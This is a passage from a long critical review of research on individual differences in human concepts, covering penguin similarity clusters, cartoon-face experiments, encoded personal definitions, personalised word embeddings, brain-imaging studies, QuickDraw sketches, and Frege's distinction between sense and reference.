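Of the nine other animals in the penguin questions, five are birds (finch, robin, chicken, eagle and ostrich) and four live in water (salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), so 20 of the 36 questions pair a bird with a sea animal. Someone who thinks of a penguin's body will choose the bird almost every time, and someone who thinks of where it lives will choose the sea animal. These two people can agree on at most about 16 questions, so the model will confidently separate them. But they differ in only one respect, which affects their answers to all 20 of those questions. The model treats these answers as 20 independent pieces of evidence, and Marti and colleagues acknowledge that it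 doesn't represent correlations between items.

Eagles are easier to judge than penguins because body and habitat mostly lead to the same answer. This may be why people largely agreed about eagles, which Neuroscience News' *Why We Disagree So Often* mentions as an exception. If so, the choice of animals explains much of the contrast between eagles and penguins. Habitat would hardly have come up if the list had been ten birds.

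If differences in how much people think about habitat account for most of the clusters, a machine would need fewer than a dozen concepts of a penguin, perhaps only one plus a number for how much weight a particular user gives to habitat. The cluster counts can't show whether separate concepts or a single weighted concept describes people better, because the model also divides people into clusters when they vary smoothly along a scale, like the people who centre blue on slightly different wavelengths.

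As one check on whether the groups are real, Marti and colleagues used a method called t-SNE to draw a map that places people with similar answers close together, then coloured each person by cluster. The colours mostly fell into separate patches. This shows that the model grouped people who answered alike, but any sensible division of a continuous spread of people would also produce patches.

The number of clusters also depends on the assumed level of noise. People saw each question twice in the same experiment, and many questions give little basis for choosing, such as whether a penguin is more like a finch or a robin. Someone might choose the robin for no particular reason, then remember and repeat the choice, and the model would count this as a settled view. If people's real consistency were 80% instead of 88%, α would be 1/3, and two people would need to match on only 24 questions instead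 of 26 to count as sharing a concept. Some clusters would probably merge. Marti and colleagues examine the effect of α in their supplementary material.

The researchers argue that their counts are, if anything, too low, because more questions would reveal more differences. That is probably true in one sense, since no two people would give identical answers to enough questions, but a larger count would then only mean that the researchers had looked more closely. It is more interesting that the count didn't rise sharply with more questions. In the feature experiment, they asked about 105 adjectives per animal instead of 36 pairs and found no more clusters, and the 2019 estimates also stayed about level as the researchers added sentences. People seem to fall into a modest number of recognisable groups, though almost everyone agreed on many of the adjectives, so those adjectives did little to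 distinguish people.

The sample was also narrow. All the participants were in the United States, and those in the first experiment had approval ratings of at least 95% from earlier tasks. Marti and colleagues describe them as relatively homogeneous and expect that people from other cultures would add variants. The ecological estimator can't account for these, because its estimate of what a sample has missed relies on the assumption that the sample comes from the population in question. Its results apply at best to Americans who do paid tasks online, not to everyone who uses the word "penguin". Careless answers would raise the count and a narrow sample would lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

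### Seals and the word "graceful"

In the feature experiment, most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting. These could be disagreements about seals and Trump, or about what counts as graceful or interesting.

Marti and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that, on several theories of concepts, the meaning of a name like "Trump" depends on the meanings of related words, so a difference over "interesting" is also a difference over "Trump". But if every difference in the meaning of "graceful" is also a difference in the concept of everything that might be graceful, then two people who have just watched the same seal for an hour, and would describe its every movement identically, could still have different concepts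 of a seal.

The experiment probably made the problem worse by allowing only single adjectives. People couldn't list "eats fish" or "lays eggs", so the list left out many plain facts and kept words that involve a standard of comparison, such as "heavy". Kidd suggests that people who have watched penguins waddle may think they are heavy, while people who have learned that birds have light skeletons may think they are light. Those people would have different beliefs about penguins. But two people who both know what a penguin weighs can also disagree about whether it is heavy, because it is heavy for a bird and light for a sea animal.

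Researchers could separate these explanations by having each person judge many animals. Someone with a generous standard for "graceful" would apply it to seals, dolphins, eagles and most of the others, whereas someone with an unusual view of seals would differ from other people only on seals. Since each participant judged just two animals, the existing data allow only a weak version of this test.

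The similarity experiment avoids the problem because it uses no adjectives. Its own difficulty is that people may compare animals in different respects, such as habitat or anatomy. But if people's representations of animals were really the same, it's unlikely that these differences and confusion over "graceful" would both produce several clusters for every word. Together, the two experiments make a decent case for conceptual diversity. They are much less convincing as an estimate of how many concepts there are, especially since both used the same model to count clusters, and that model tends to find several.

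Referential ambiguity may also account for some of the remaining disagreement, a possibility that a later experiment with cartoon faces takes up.

### Expecting others to agree

On every trial of the first experiment, people guessed how many others out of 100 would give the same answer they did. They guessed about two thirds whether hardly anyone agreed with them or as many as 80% did, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone shared. Even when almost nobody else gave their answer, people usually thought they were in the majority.

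Marti and colleagues don't think people neglected this part of the task. Guesses rose for the most popular answers, and across all answers the rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45. The guesses were also mixed in with the similarity questions, which people answered consistently. The 2019 study had found the same tendency with borderline cases, where the second most common guess was that everybody would agree.

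The researchers describe this as a strong bias towards believing that other people share one's concepts, and connect it with the false consensus effect in psychology. But a rational person who knew nothing about other people would also guess two thirds. Suppose you think every possible split of opinion, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely, and your only evidence is your own answer. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard result in probability, then implies that you should expect (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, of other people to agree with you.

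Whether people overestimate agreement on average depends on how often they really agree, and the paper leaves that figure in doubt. Guesses of two thirds are about 17 points too high if two people agree half the time, but right on average if they agree two thirds of the time. A graph of guesses against actual agreement can be misleading. The 2019 version has one point for each possible answer, and because the shares of two opposite answers add up to 100%, the actual figures average 50% however much people agree. A rare answer also counts as much as a common one, although far fewer people gave it.

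So the evidence for a general bias is weaker than it looks, but the study still shows that people are poor at telling which of their own answers are unusual. Someone who thinks a penguin is more like a whale than a chicken has no particular sense of whether most people agree, and so has no reason to explain what they mean by "penguin" before using the word.

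## Tests with cartoon faces and personal definitions

In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate referential ambiguity from conceptual diversity by comparing faces that look clearly happy or sad with faces that are hard to classify. If all the disagreement came from referential ambiguity, people should disagree only about the hard faces. Disagreement about a clearly happy face would suggest conceptual diversity.

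### Making faces in a chain

The faces are simple cartoons called Chernoff faces, which a computer draws from eight numbers that control features such as the mouth, the eyebrows and the width of the nose. Liu and colleagues recruited 253 people online. Some had to make faces look as happy as possible and some as sad as possible. The rest had to make faces so ambiguous that they themselves were unsure whether the faces were happy.

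These people were working in chains without knowing it. Each chain began with a random face. The first person used a slider to change one feature, such as the mouth, and the computer passed the new face to another person, who changed a different feature. After eight steps, people had adjusted every feature once. Each of the 42 chains ran for ten such rounds, which produced 3,360 faces.

Harrison and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020). It resembles the Gibbs sampler in the Berkeley study, except that people make the choices that a computer would otherwise make at random. To see why it should work, imagine the whole range of faces that people would call happy, with the most typical ones being the most common. Suppose a chain's current face is a random draw from this range, and the next person has to set the mouth. If they choose each mouth shape as often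 as it occurs among happy faces that share the other seven features, the new face is also a random draw from the range. A chain that starts somewhere else gradually approaches the same state. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), which puts GPT-4 in the place of the people, writes the assumption about each choice as

p(choose *i*) = p(*x*ₖ = *i* | *x*₋ₖ, *c*),

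where *x*ₖ is the feature on the slider, *x*₋ₖ stands for the other features and *c* is the category, such as "happy".

People trying to make a face as happy as possible may not choose like this. They have different ideas about the best mouth, so the chain keeps moving, whereas it would settle on one very happy face if everyone agreed on the best mouth and always picked it. Their differences become part of the range of faces the chain produces, so it shows what the group finds happy without separating its members' views. According to *Gibbs Sampling with People*, a chain that one person completes alone reflects that person's representation. Liu and colleagues didn't need individual chains for their first experiment, because they only wanted faces for other people to rate.

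### Disagreement about clear faces

Another 684 people rated 1,028 of the faces. Each person saw twenty faces and used six sliders to rate how happy, surprised, sad, angry, fearful and disgusted each one looked. After one round of adjustments, the faces from the happiness chains already looked happier and less sad. The ambiguous faces at first became sadder, then less sad, and ended up fitting "happy" and "sad" about equally well.

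The researchers first measured disagreement about valence, meaning how positive or negative a face looks. They averaged each person's ratings for happy and surprised into a positive score, and those for the other four emotions into a negative score. They treated the two scores as a point and used the distance between two raters' points to measure their disagreement. The average distance was 0.88 for ambiguous faces, 0.72 for happy faces and 0.71 for sad faces. Two people who moved all six sliders at random would be about 1.1 apart. So ambiguity increased disagreement by a little over a fifth, but people also disagreed a good deal about the clear faces.

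Ratings on the "happy" slider alone followed the opposite pattern, varying more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones. Both results can be true, because people might agree that an ambiguous face is only moderately happy but disagree about whether it looks angry or surprised. The reversal didn't extend to "sad" ratings, which varied slightly less for sad faces than for ambiguous ones.

Liu and colleagues considered a more mundane explanation, that people's ratings simply spread out more at the high end of a slider. They had already standardized each person's ratings to remove differences in how far people generally move the slider. They also checked whether disagreement grew with the average rating. As the average rose, people disagreed slightly more about "sad" among the sad faces but less about "happy" among the happy faces, so high ratings don't always go with more disagreement.

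A different version of this explanation is consistent with the checks. Ratings on a slider can vary most when their average is near the middle and least when it is near either end. If the sad faces mostly scored below the middle on "sad" and the happy faces mostly scored above it on "happy", the spread would rise with the average for the sad faces and fall for the happy ones, as it did. Standardized ratings can't rule this out, because a standardized score of zero is a person's own average, which may lie anywhere on the slider.

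People varied less in how sad they found the happy faces (standard deviation 0.46) than in how happy they found them (0.59), and the researchers conclude from this that imprecise use of the slider can't explain all the variation. If people were equally imprecise with both words, imprecision could account for at most 0.46²/0.59², or about 61%, of the variance in the "happy" ratings, leaving at least 39% for real differences. But it's easier to be precise about how sad a beaming face is, since you can push the slider to the bottom, so imprecision may account for more than 61%.

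Liu and colleagues expect one person's ratings to vary more for ambiguous faces than for clear ones, but they report no repeated ratings. It is therefore unknown how much of the variation in the "happy" ratings reflects individuals' inconsistency rather than differences between people. Having people rate the same face twice would have helped separate the two.

Even the extra disagreement about ambiguous faces, which Liu and colleagues treat as the effect of referential ambiguity, may reflect differences in people's concepts. The last person to adjust an ambiguous face was aiming for the edge of their own concept of happiness, so someone with a broader concept may find the same face plainly happy. People whose concepts differ only in breadth would disagree most about these faces. The disagreement about clear faces is better evidence for conceptual diversity, though it isn't conclusive without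 a retest.

### Turning definitions into numbers

A slider rating doesn't explain why someone finds a face only moderately happy. Durstewitz and Buehler instead asked 125 people, mostly students and mostly in Europe, to define nine everyday concepts in their own words. Each person completed sentences such as "A plant is..." in 100 to 150 characters. The researchers corrected the spelling and left out thirteen unusable definitions, including one that described chess as a food, presumably because the writer confused it with cheese. They then removed the opening words and ran the rest through a *sentence encoder*, a program that turns a whole sentence into an embedding. Developers train these encoders to give similar embeddings to sentences that people judge similar in meaning.

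The dissimilarity of two definitions is half of one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it runs from 0 to 1. For each concept, Durstewitz and Buehler split the dissimilarity δᵢⱼ between persons *i* and *j* into four parts:

δᵢⱼ = α + *a*ᵢ + *a*ⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here α is the average dissimilarity between two people, and *a*ᵢ is how much further person *i*'s definition lies from everyone else's than the average person's does. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is whatever is particular to the pair *i* and *j*.

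*Sharedness* is 1 − α, so a higher value means people's definitions are more alike. (The paper's abstract describes sharedness as the expected dissimilarity itself, but the equations and results use 1 − α.) *Idiosyncrasy* is the share of the variance that comes from individuals rather than pairs. It equals 2τ²/(2τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of the *a* terms and σ² is the variance of the ε terms.

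| Concept | Sharedness | Idiosyncrasy |
|---|---|---|
| plant | 0.787 | 0.687 |
| flower | 0.814 | 0.701 |
| rose | 0.846 | 0.695 |
| clothing | 0.809 | 0.666 |
| jacket | 0.847 | 0.725 |
| blazer | 0.833 | 0.690 |
| game | 0.789 | 0.646 |
| board game | 0.815 | 0.697 |
| chess | 0.822 | 0.689 |

The broadest concept in each group of three was the least shared. Durstewitz and Buehler had also expected people to agree more about natural things than about clothes or games, because everyone learns about natural things from the same examples, such as roses, but they found no more agreement.

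All the sharedness values look high, as would those for unrelated words. Definitions of a rose and a jacket would score 0.665, and definitions of a rose and a flower would score 0.798. So two people's definitions of "plant" were, on average, slightly less alike than definitions of a rose and a flower. Their definitions could differ this much without either person being confused about plants, because there are many true things to say about plants and 150 characters leave room for only a few.

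### What idiosyncrasy can show

Durstewitz and Buehler take the high idiosyncrasy values as support for Hampton's idea that each person has a stable idio-prototype. But each person defined each concept only once, and idiosyncrasy can be high without any stable differences between people.

Suppose everyone shares exactly one concept of a plant, but each person's definition misses it by a random amount that day. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the embedding be a single number, and let person *i*'s definition lie at a distance *n*ᵢ from the shared concept, where *n*ᵢ follows a normal distribution with variance 1. For embeddings of equal length, Durstewitz and Buehler's dissimilarity is proportional to the squared distance between the two definitions, which is

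(*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ)² = *n*ᵢ² + *n*ⱼ² − 2*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ.

The first two terms belong to the individuals and have a variance of 2 each. The last term belongs to the pair and has a variance of 4. Idiosyncrasy is therefore 4/8, or 0.5, although nobody in this example has a concept of their own. Using more numbers per embedding gives the same result. Scaling every embedding to the same length, as Durstewitz and Buehler do, lowers the figure, but a rough calculation for definitions about as similar as theirs still gives between a quarter and a half.

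The measured values, 0.646 to 0.725, are higher than this, so some definitions were further from the rest than they would be if all were evenly scattered. A few people with stable but unusual concepts could have caused that, and so could a few who wrote in a hurry. About four in five participants weren't native English speakers, so fluency may also have contributed. If the same people's definitions were far from everyone else's on all nine concepts, writing style would be the most likely cause. A second round of definitions would show whether these differences lasted. Bellezza's 1984 experiment, which included a second round, is still better evidence for stable differences.

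### Predicting choices from definitions

Durstewitz and Buehler also tested whether a person's definition of a concept predicts which examples that person finds typical. For each concept, people answered two questions by choosing between two descriptions. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers encoded both descriptions and predicted that each person would choose the one closer to their own definition.

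These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When people answered three of the questions again in the same session, they repeated their answers 89.3% of the time, which sets a rough ceiling on prediction accuracy. Durstewitz and Buehler note that people may have remembered their first answers, so the real ceiling is probably lower.

When the researchers predicted one person's choices from another person's definition, they were still right 60.6% of the time, so about four fifths of the improvement over guessing came from what people's definitions have in common. The remaining 2.4 percentage points are a small but statistically reliable difference, which suggests that a person's definition also reflects something particular to that person. Hampton and Passanisi, and later Djalal and colleagues, found a similarly weak link between the features a person associates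 with a concept and that person's choices.

Guessing the more popular answer to every question would have been right 72% of the time, according to the counts in the paper. This would have predicted these participants' choices better than the encoder did using their personal definitions. The comparison is a little unfair, because it uses people's actual choices, which the encoder never had.

### The same encoder for every writer

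A sentence encoder uses the same mapping from language to vectors for everyone. If two people both write that a plant is a living thing that grows in soil and needs water, their definitions get identical embeddings, even if one person is picturing an oak and the other an orchid. The encoder also treats the word "graceful" the same way when two people mean different things by it, as in the seal example. So the method can detect only differences that people put into words, and only if the different wording changes the embedding.

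The opposite error is also possible. Two people with the same idea of a plant may phrase it differently, and the encoder may place their sentences too far apart. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that wording could affect their results, and that people asked for a definition may recite something like a dictionary entry. Measured sharedness could therefore be too high or too low.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two other encoders. These produced rankings of pairs of people, from most to least alike, that correlated with the main encoder's at between 0.74 and 0.84, so the results don't depend entirely on one program. But the encoders sometimes gave very different results for the same definitions. All but one of 115 people found a T-shirt more typical of clothing than a pair of shoes. The main encoder predicted the answer correctly for only 64% of them, while the other two did so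 for about 94%. On a question about blazers, the three encoders' accuracy was 72%, 77% and 28%. Comparing encoders also can't reveal an error they all share, such as treating "graceful" as if it meant the same to everyone.

If the distances reflect something about people, they should be related to facts about those people. In a companion paper to Durstewitz and Buehler, Durstewitz tested this by applying the same method to the Small World of Words, a large collection of answers in which people gave the first three words that came to mind for each cue. He turned each answer into a sentence of the form "*plant* is associated with..." and encoded it. For 10 of 25 social and economic concepts, including education and ethnicity, people who differed more in age also differed significantly more in their associations. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. For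 6 of 25 climate and ecology concepts, people who differed more in how far they lived from the equator also differed significantly more in their associations. The correlations were at most about 0.20, so age and latitude explain little of the variation, but the distances are evidently not just noise.

Durstewitz also gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task for 25 sensitive concepts. For 22 of them, the model's associations were, on average, closer to a person's than two people's were to each other. We would expect this from any answer near the middle of the group, even one that matches no particular person's. In the one-number example above, a definition exactly at the shared centre has an average squared distance of 1 from people's definitions, while two people's definitions have an average squared distance of 2 from each other.

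### Word models built from one person's posts

Researchers can build a separate model of word meanings from each person's own writing, instead of using the same encoder for everyone's sentences. *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* (Johns, 2024) did this for 500 Reddit users, each of whom had written between 3.8 and 32.3 million words. These models count which words occur near each other, so words that appear near similar words get similar representations. If one user mostly uses "plant" near words about soil and another near words about electricity, their representations of "plant" will differ, even if both would define it the same way.

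Johns found that users differed considerably in what words meant to them, and that concreteness partly explained which words differed most. In the Small World of Words, Durstewitz likewise found that people's associations were more alike for concrete words, but the correlation across 7,619 words was only 0.17. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (2021), Wang and Bi found the same tendency in brain recordings.

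Durstewitz and Buehler object that Johns's method confuses what people mean with what they talk about. The user who connects plants with electricity may work at a power station. Reddit users choose which communities to join and adapt their language to the audience, so they may use a word differently without having different concepts. This also limits what repeated measurements can show. Durstewitz and Buehler count Johns's study among those in which people match themselves better than they match others, but someone who posts about gardening every week would match themselves well whatever they meant by "plant". Asking everyone for a definition avoids this problem because they all have the same task.

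Using a separate model for each user also partly assumes a common language. If a model represents "plant" by how often it occurs near "green" and "alive", then comparing two users' representations assumes that both users mean the same thing by "green" and "alive".

Researchers can also combine a shared model with a personal one. In *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020) learned one embedding per word from the combined posts of 100 Reddit users, plus a correction to it for each user. The nearest neighbours of "health" included "medical" and "insurance" in the shared embeddings, but "mental", "professional" and "conduct" in one user's. Adding the personal embeddings lowered perplexity, a standard measure of uncertainty in predicting the next word, by 4.7%. Some of that gain came from having more numbers per word, since doubling the size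 of the shared embeddings lowered perplexity by about 2%.

The words with the largest personal corrections included many function words (grammatical words such as "of" and "but"). People can hardly differ much in their concept of "of", so the corrections must partly capture writing style. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that the personal embeddings mix topic and style. This matters a lot if a machine is supposed to learn what a person means, but not if it only has to predict what they will type next.

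In *Grounding Computational Models of Language in the Social Environment*, a talk about the same kind of personal models, Johns (2023) reported that similarity scores averaged over all 500 users fitted every dataset he tested better than any single user's scores did. If those datasets consist of averaged human ratings, as word-similarity datasets usually do, the result shows that averaging the models' scores helps predict people's average ratings. Researchers would have to test a personal model on its own user's judgments to find out whether it predicts them better than the average does.

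## Evidence from brain recordings and drawings

Researchers can compare brain recordings or drawings without interpreting verbal answers, which avoids some of the problems with definitions and posts.

Most of the brain studies use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. When someone sees an object or hears a word, some voxels become more active and others less. Researchers treat this pattern as a list of numbers, much like an embedding. They then build a dissimilarity matrix from the distances between the patterns for different objects.

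### Predicting a person's own judgments

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, scanned people's brains on two days while they looked at photographs of objects. Some photographs came from the participant's own life and others were unfamiliar, according to MRC CBU's *Do you see what I see* (2014), a summary from the researchers' institute. In early visual cortex and in inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, each person's matrix was stable across the two days and differed from other people's.

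Participants also judged how dissimilar the objects were. Distances in inferior temporal cortex predicted these judgments, including the part specific to each person. Researchers can isolate that part by checking whether a person's brain distances match their own judgments better than they match other people's. If Ana's brain distances correlated at 0.30 with her own judgments and at 0.20 with everyone else's, the difference of 0.10 would reflect something particular to Ana. Charest and colleagues call the accuracy of their predictions modest. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* later applied the same kind of index to objects within a single category and found that activity in two other regions of the temporal lobe also gave person-specific predictions.

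These experiments concern pictures of particular objects, not words. Someone who sees a photograph of their own mug may think of the kitchen where they keep it, but that hardly affects what they mean when they ask for a mug. *Decoding individual identity from brain activity elicited in imagining common experiences* is a little closer to language. In that study, 26 people imagined themselves in 20 common scenarios, such as shopping or a wedding. Models built from a person's own descriptions and ratings of the scenarios predicted that person's brain activity better than models built from other people's. But people who imagine different weddings can still have the same concept of a wedding.

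### Differences in anatomy and noise

Brains differ in layout, so two people's activity can look different voxel by voxel even if they represent everything in the same way. *Shared visual categories, individual neural representations* trained programs to identify the category of picture a person was looking at from their brain activity. A program trained on someone's first session was right 65.5% of the time in their second session. Programs trained on other people, with voxels matched by position, were right 42.2% of the time. Some of that gap must come from imperfect voxel matching, but the two percentages don't show how much.

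Comparing distances instead of voxels removes much of the problem, but not all of it. Each voxel pools many neurons, and the folds of a person's cortex affect which neurons share a voxel. This could distort the measured distances in the same way on both days, so repeated scans rule out random noise much better than they rule out anatomy. The link to judgments is better evidence against an anatomical explanation, since there is no obvious reason why the folds in someone's cortex should be related to which objects they judge to be alike.

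Another approach is to align people's brain activity mathematically and see what differences remain. Han and Bonner (2025), in *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience*, did this with recordings of 43 people watching four films. For each pair of people, they used three films to find the dimensions along which the two people's responses varied together most, then measured how much the pair's responses had in common on the fourth. Pairs who were more alike on one half of the films tended to be more alike on the other half, across more than a hundred dimensions. Pairs with more similar brain responses also gave more similar accounts of the films afterwards.

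Differences in layout can't easily explain these results, but differences in attention might. Someone who paid little attention throughout would have unusual brain activity during every film and also remember the films differently.

### Personal signatures in response to stories

*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant, 2025) used speech instead of pictures. The researchers scanned 24 people while they listened to the same stories for about two hours. For each voxel in each person's brain, they fitted a model that predicts activity from the meanings of the words in the story. The model's weights describe which meanings the voxel responds to. The researchers then measured how far one person's weights would have to move to match the distribution of everyone else's. People differed systematically, most of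 all in regions that represent social information.

According to Durstewitz and Buehler, the person-specific signatures in this study explain over 30% of the variance within the same participant but less than 2% in other people. If a signature describes how someone departs from the group, it should explain very little about anyone else, so the second figure doesn't mean that people share only 2% of their representations. The 30% figure is more informative if the researchers tested each signature on recordings they hadn't used to derive it. Otherwise, it would partly reflect noise in the recordings.

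A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) asked how well a person's weights from one half of the stories would match their weights from the other half. The reviewer also noted that the method scales each voxel's weights by how accurately the model predicts that voxel, so differences in prediction accuracy could appear as differences in representation. The study also doesn't link the signatures to behaviour. A person with an unusual response to social words may understand them differently or just have cared more about the characters.

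### A shared geometry across people and languages

In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed brain recordings from 227 people listening to Chinese, English or French, and trained a decoder to use brain activity to reconstruct what people were hearing. A decoder trained on speakers of one language did better than chance on speakers of another, in all six directions between the three languages. It would not have done so if people's representations had nothing in common.

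Guo and colleagues also compared distance matrices for 112 of these people, who heard the same story in different languages. Each person's matrix correlated positively with the average matrix of people who heard the story in another language, meaning that parts of the story that produced dissimilar brain patterns in one language tended to do so in the others. Agreement between languages was lowest in regions that handle sensation and movement and rose towards association cortex, which combines information from many sources.

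Barsalou's complaint about averages applies here too, since a person can match a group's average much better than they match any member of the group. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each person's measured distances comes from shared structure, 10% from structure specific to that person and 80% from noise. Two people's distances then correlate at 0.10, while one person's distances on two days correlate at 0.20. The average of a large group retains only the shared structure, so each person correlates with it at √0.10, or about 0.32. Comparing individuals with the group average would therefore correctly show shared structure in everyone, and scanning people twice would also correctly show that they match themselves twice as well as they match each other.

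The imaginary raters Ana and Ben disagree about the penguin, but both rate the chicken and the whale as the least similar of the six pairs. A decoder that had to tell a passage about chickens from one about whales could work for both of them.

The same brain regions can carry both structure that people share and structure specific to each person. Botch and Finn (2024), in *Neural representations of concreteness and concrete concepts are specific to the individual*, had 45 people each listen to four stories and measured how activity in each region changed with the concreteness of the words. Regions where each person's pattern was more consistent from story to story also tended to be regions where people's patterns were more alike, with a correlation of 0.78 across regions. This may be why association cortex can show the most agreement between languages while some of its social regions show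 the largest personal differences.

Layout and geometry can also change in opposite directions. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (Petre, Lindquist and Wager, 2026) compared the two in the same brains. The layout of activity became less alike between people from sensory regions to higher ones, while the distances between activity patterns became more alike.

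People's concepts differ in more than the details. Han and Bonner found that individual differences were most reliable in the dimensions that carried the most variance. There is also some evidence that people share the broad outline of their concepts. Tuckute (2025), in *A Two Dimensional Space Linguistic Representations Shared*, found that only two components of the brain's response to sentences generalized robustly across people, one related to how hard a sentence is to process and the other to how abstract its meaning is. Together they accounted for about 32% of the explainable variance. The rest is not necessarily all personal, because some shared components may have been too weak to detect.

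Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared text from different languages in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They found that relations between meanings in the same subject area were similar across languages, but relations between meanings in different subject areas varied.

### Billions of drawings

A drawing can show details that a word leaves out. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches from 236 countries and territories. The sketches come from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw one of 344 things while a neural network tries to recognise it.

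To find distinct versions of each concept, the researchers took the 100 countries with the most sketches and used at most 10,000 sketches per concept from each. This cap kept the United States, which supplied 41% of all sketches, from dominating. An image model turned each of the remaining 223 million sketches into an embedding of 384 numbers, which the researchers reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. A clustering program then grouped dense patches of points and treated scattered points as noise. If it classed too many of a concept's points as noise, the researchers instead laid a grid over the map and joined neighbouring crowded squares.

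The median concept had two clusters. Donuts had one, watermelons had nine, and crows, the one extreme case, had 21. These numbers aren't comparable with the Berkeley estimate of ten to thirty variants, because Pera and colleagues treated any patch containing less than 1% of a concept's sketches as noise, which excludes rare variants.

Some of the clusters clearly don't reflect different concepts. Drawings of fish split into those facing left and those facing right, but two people who draw fish facing opposite ways can have the same concept of a fish. Drawings of pizza split into slices and whole pizzas, but people who draw a slice know that pizzas also come whole. The image model responds mainly to shape, so the cluster most similar to pizza slices was triangles, and whole pizzas ranked 284th out of 344. Phones are a better candidate for a real difference. Someone who draws a landline when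 most people draw a smartphone may have a different prototype of a phone, or may just find a landline easier to recognise in a quick sketch.

The game also influences what people draw. Players want the computer to recognise their sketch, and the dataset contains only sketches that it did recognise, sometimes before the player had finished. An unusual sketch is presumably less likely to be recognised, so the data probably understate how much people's drawings vary. Pera and colleagues also mention differences in drawing devices. They compare sketches and countries, not individuals, so their results can't show whether the person who drew a slice today would draw a whole pizza next week. Asking the same people to draw each thing several times, and to rate how typical different examples are, would help separate drawing habits from prototypes.

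Countries differed systematically in how strongly they favoured each cluster, which the researchers measured with odds ratios. For example, if 60% of one country's pizza drawings were slices, compared with 40% elsewhere, the odds ratio would be (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25. Linking the countries with the most similar preferences produced regional groups, including English-speaking countries, South America and post-Soviet Eurasia. These links matched cultural distances from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, 32% more closely than links based on word embeddings did.

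The comparison with words is not quite fair, because the researchers gave each country a single main language. The United States and Australia therefore have identical word-based links to Italy and every other country. Unlike drawings, this measure can't distinguish countries that share a language, even if their people use the words differently. A difference between countries is also weak evidence about a particular user. In the pizza example, 40% of people in the slice-drawing country would still draw something else.

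### Abstract words and things people can touch

The Berkeley participants' concepts of politicians differed more than their concepts of animals, but politicians are hardly abstract. Wang and Bi's *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* tested the effect of abstractness directly, with 20 adults and 90 words. Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90* describes the words as Chinese nouns ranging from physical objects to logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect". The more abstract a word was, the more participants differed in how they rated its relation to other words and in their brain activity. Wang and Bi could model the size of these differences from how much sensory or language experience people associate with a word.

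Low agreement about abstract words could mean that each person has a stable representation of their own, or that nobody's representation is stable. Botch and Finn tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing whether people could be identified from their brain activity across different stories. With 45 people, guessing would succeed 2.2% of the time. Activity for concrete nouns identified the right person 14% of the time on average across brain regions, compared with 6.4% for abstract nouns. So representations of abstract words may vary more between people partly because they vary more within each person, in which case less of the variation would reflect stable differences between people. However, Botch and Finn pooled many words into one concrete pattern and one abstract pattern, so they didn't test whether a person's pattern for any particular word is stable.

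A larger study contradicts the finding that brain activity varies more between people for abstract words. *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, combined three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants and 806 nouns in total. People's activity patterns agreed more for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. In the default mode network, a group of regions that includes much of association cortex, the correlations between concreteness and agreement were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. The researchers suggest that social and emotional experience grounds abstract words, much as sensory experience grounds concrete ones. But they compared the spatial layout of activity, so the result could also reflect how well people's brains line up in the regions that respond to each kind of word.

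The drawings can't resolve this disagreement, since all 344 concepts are things people can draw. They do offer a clue about concrete words, but the paper describes it in two ways. Its abstract describes variation as strongest for things people handle, while its results show that sketches of such things fall more neatly into clusters, with fewer left over as noise. Neat clusters don't imply much variation, because a concept that everyone draws the same way, like a donut, also forms one. At most, the results show that people draw things they can handle in ways that are easier to recognise, and there may still be several such ways to draw a single concept.

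## The claim that people share concepts despite these differences

Ana and Ben disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, but at a zoo they would identify the same birds as penguins. Many philosophers would conclude that they share the concept of a penguin, and that the experiments measured something other than concepts. Some AI researchers also expect people and machines to arrive at much the same concepts, because both learn from the same world.

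### Concepts and conceptions

In his 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference", Frege distinguished the thing a word refers to from the word's sense, the way it presents that thing, and from the ideas each person connects with the word. He compared them to a view of the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope is the sense, which anyone can look at, and the image on each observer's retina is a private idea. A painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with the name Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse, but they are all talking about the same horse.

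Frege allowed that even the sense can vary. One person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, while another thinks of him as the man from Stagira who taught Alexander. Frege thought ordinary language could tolerate this as long as both people referred to the same man, though a science should avoid it.

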